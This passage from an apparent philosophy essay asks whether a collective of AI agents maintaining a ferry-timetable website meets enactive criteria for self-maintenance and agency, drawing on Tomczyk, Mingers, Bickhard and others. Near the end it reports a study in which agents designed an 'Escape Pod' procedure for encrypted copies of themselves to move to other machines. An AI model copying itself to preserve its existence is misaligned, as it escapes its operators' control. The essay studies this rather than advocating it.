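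The physical storage of the notes decays. A server's working memory loses its contents unless circuits refresh it many times a second, and the charge in a storage chip leaks away over years. The hardware and the operator counter this decay, while the agents keep the notes useful. If only physical upkeep counts towards closure, the ferry collective's software isn't closed.

A designer could add decay by deleting any note that no agent had confirmed for thirty days. The notes would then survive only through the agents' activity, like the records in Egbert and Barandiaran's robot. This built-in decay has a parallel in cells, which mark many of their own proteins for destruction. The comparison would be closer if the agents maintained the deletion program themselves.

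### Refusals and counterevidence

Most embodied and enactive authors would not accept that the ferry collective has a stake in its own survival, however well it kept its notes. *Every body's gotta eat* reserves such a stake for systems that must keep seeking energy to rebuild their own constraints and would fall apart for good if they stopped. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly deny that language models are individuals with norms. These authors could still accept that the three kinds of files maintain one another and are closed in the 2015 sense, but reply that such closure is too minimal to matter.

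In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) stress that the surrounding world helps make agency possible and partly constitutes it, so they cannot easily treat the need for outside support as an objection by itself. They would want to know how the agents and their surroundings shape each other.

It is also unclear how much precariousness explains. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that it gives a system a reason to avoid states in which it can't survive, but doesn't make any survivable state better than another. He doubts that this could account for enjoyment or creativity. If he is right, decay explains less about an organism's values than the refusal assumes, and adding decay to an AI collective would do little to give it values.

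Hinrichs and colleagues name two findings that would count against their view. The first is a digital system that reaches human-level cognition without using a prohibitive amount of energy. AI systems already match or exceed people at many kinds of intellectual work, so this condition may be partly met, depending on what counts as prohibitive. But it would be a strange test of closure, which doesn't depend on capability. The second finding is more relevant. It would be that physical measures of autonomy reach brain-like values on silicon without a continuous flow of energy maintaining the organization. The obvious counterexample to *Every body's gotta eat* would be a machine that had to find energy and rebuild itself to avoid falling apart, but still showed no sign of acting for its own sake.

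### Groups with living members

Tomczyk is more permissive, arguing that a group of people can meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency even if the group itself is not alive. Its members' relationships hold it together, and it makes the norms that guide it. One of her examples, from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass, is a queue, where people together produce a norm that makes each of them wait and that none of them could produce alone.

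The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a self-producing system has to produce its own components, and a group doesn't produce its members. People come from biological processes outside the group, can leave when they like and may belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications as the components, each leading to further communications. Mingers replies that Luhmann never adequately explains how communications arise without people to produce them.

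In one respect, AI collectives meet Mingers's objection better than human groups do, because an agent can help to make another agent by writing its instructions and starting it. But his reply to Luhmann still applies, since messages and notes need a model to produce them and the collective doesn't produce the model.

Tomczyk's argument is harder to apply to AI collectives. She concludes that groups can be agents, but that their living members are directly responsible for meeting the conditions of normativity and interactional asymmetry. A collective made entirely of AI agents has no living members. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment and doesn't rule out that one could someday be an agent.

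Her approach allows an observer to draw the boundary differently. She discusses Fred Cummins's reply to the example of the kitten warmed by its mother. If the whole cat family counts as one system, the warming comes from inside it. An observer could likewise count the ferry website's engineers as part of the collective, which would then include people who maintain the servers and could supply the norms. For this larger group to be closed, the agents would have to maintain something that the engineers' work depends on, perhaps by earning the money that pays for it. But the group would then be a company that uses AI, which is a less surprising example of a group agent.

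By Tomczyk's standard, evidence that outsiders imposed all of a group's norms would count against calling it an agent. An artificial system with no living members that developed its own norms would show that living members aren't necessary.

### Self-maintenance by degrees

Other writers think self-maintenance comes in degrees. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* reports the philosopher Mark Bickhard's view that a candle flame maintains itself, though in a severely limited way compared with a living thing. A bacterium can change direction when conditions get worse, which Bickhard calls recursive self-maintenance, but a flame can't change what it does when the wax runs low. On this view, the ferry collective might rank above a flame in flexibility, because its agents can switch to a different source when a website closes. But a flame maintains the physical conditions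 for its own existence, while the agents maintain only files, so it may be impossible to place both on a single scale.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, distinguish autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness, and propose testing a system for a profile of features instead of placing it on a single scale. They define an autonomous system as one that regenerates the constraints that make it up while staying open to matter from outside. These constraints act, decay and regenerate over different timescales. A collective could therefore do well at planning ahead and poorly at regeneration. A profile suits AI systems because their abilities are so uneven, but it also means that a high score for planning is not evidence of closure.

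Enactive authors disagree about what comes in degrees. Tomczyk notes that Di Paolo treats self-production as all or nothing, while adaptivity, a system's ability to improve its situation in bad conditions, can vary. Masumori and colleagues prefer to treat lifelike autonomy as a matter of degree. Their agents designed an "Escape Pod" procedure, in which the group would confirm that an agent's host machine had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. Using it would be a clear case of agents maintaining one another, but Masumori and colleagues do not report that any copy moved.

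Even if closure comes in degrees, it must be possible for a system to have none. López-Díaz and Gershenson want claims about agency to rest on interventions that could count against them. For the ferry website, researchers could lock the agents' role instructions for several months while the ferry companies kept changing their timetables and websites. If the notes and scripts stayed as accurate as before, the agents' revisions of the instructions would have contributed nothing to the other files, even if the table of dependences listed a contribution.
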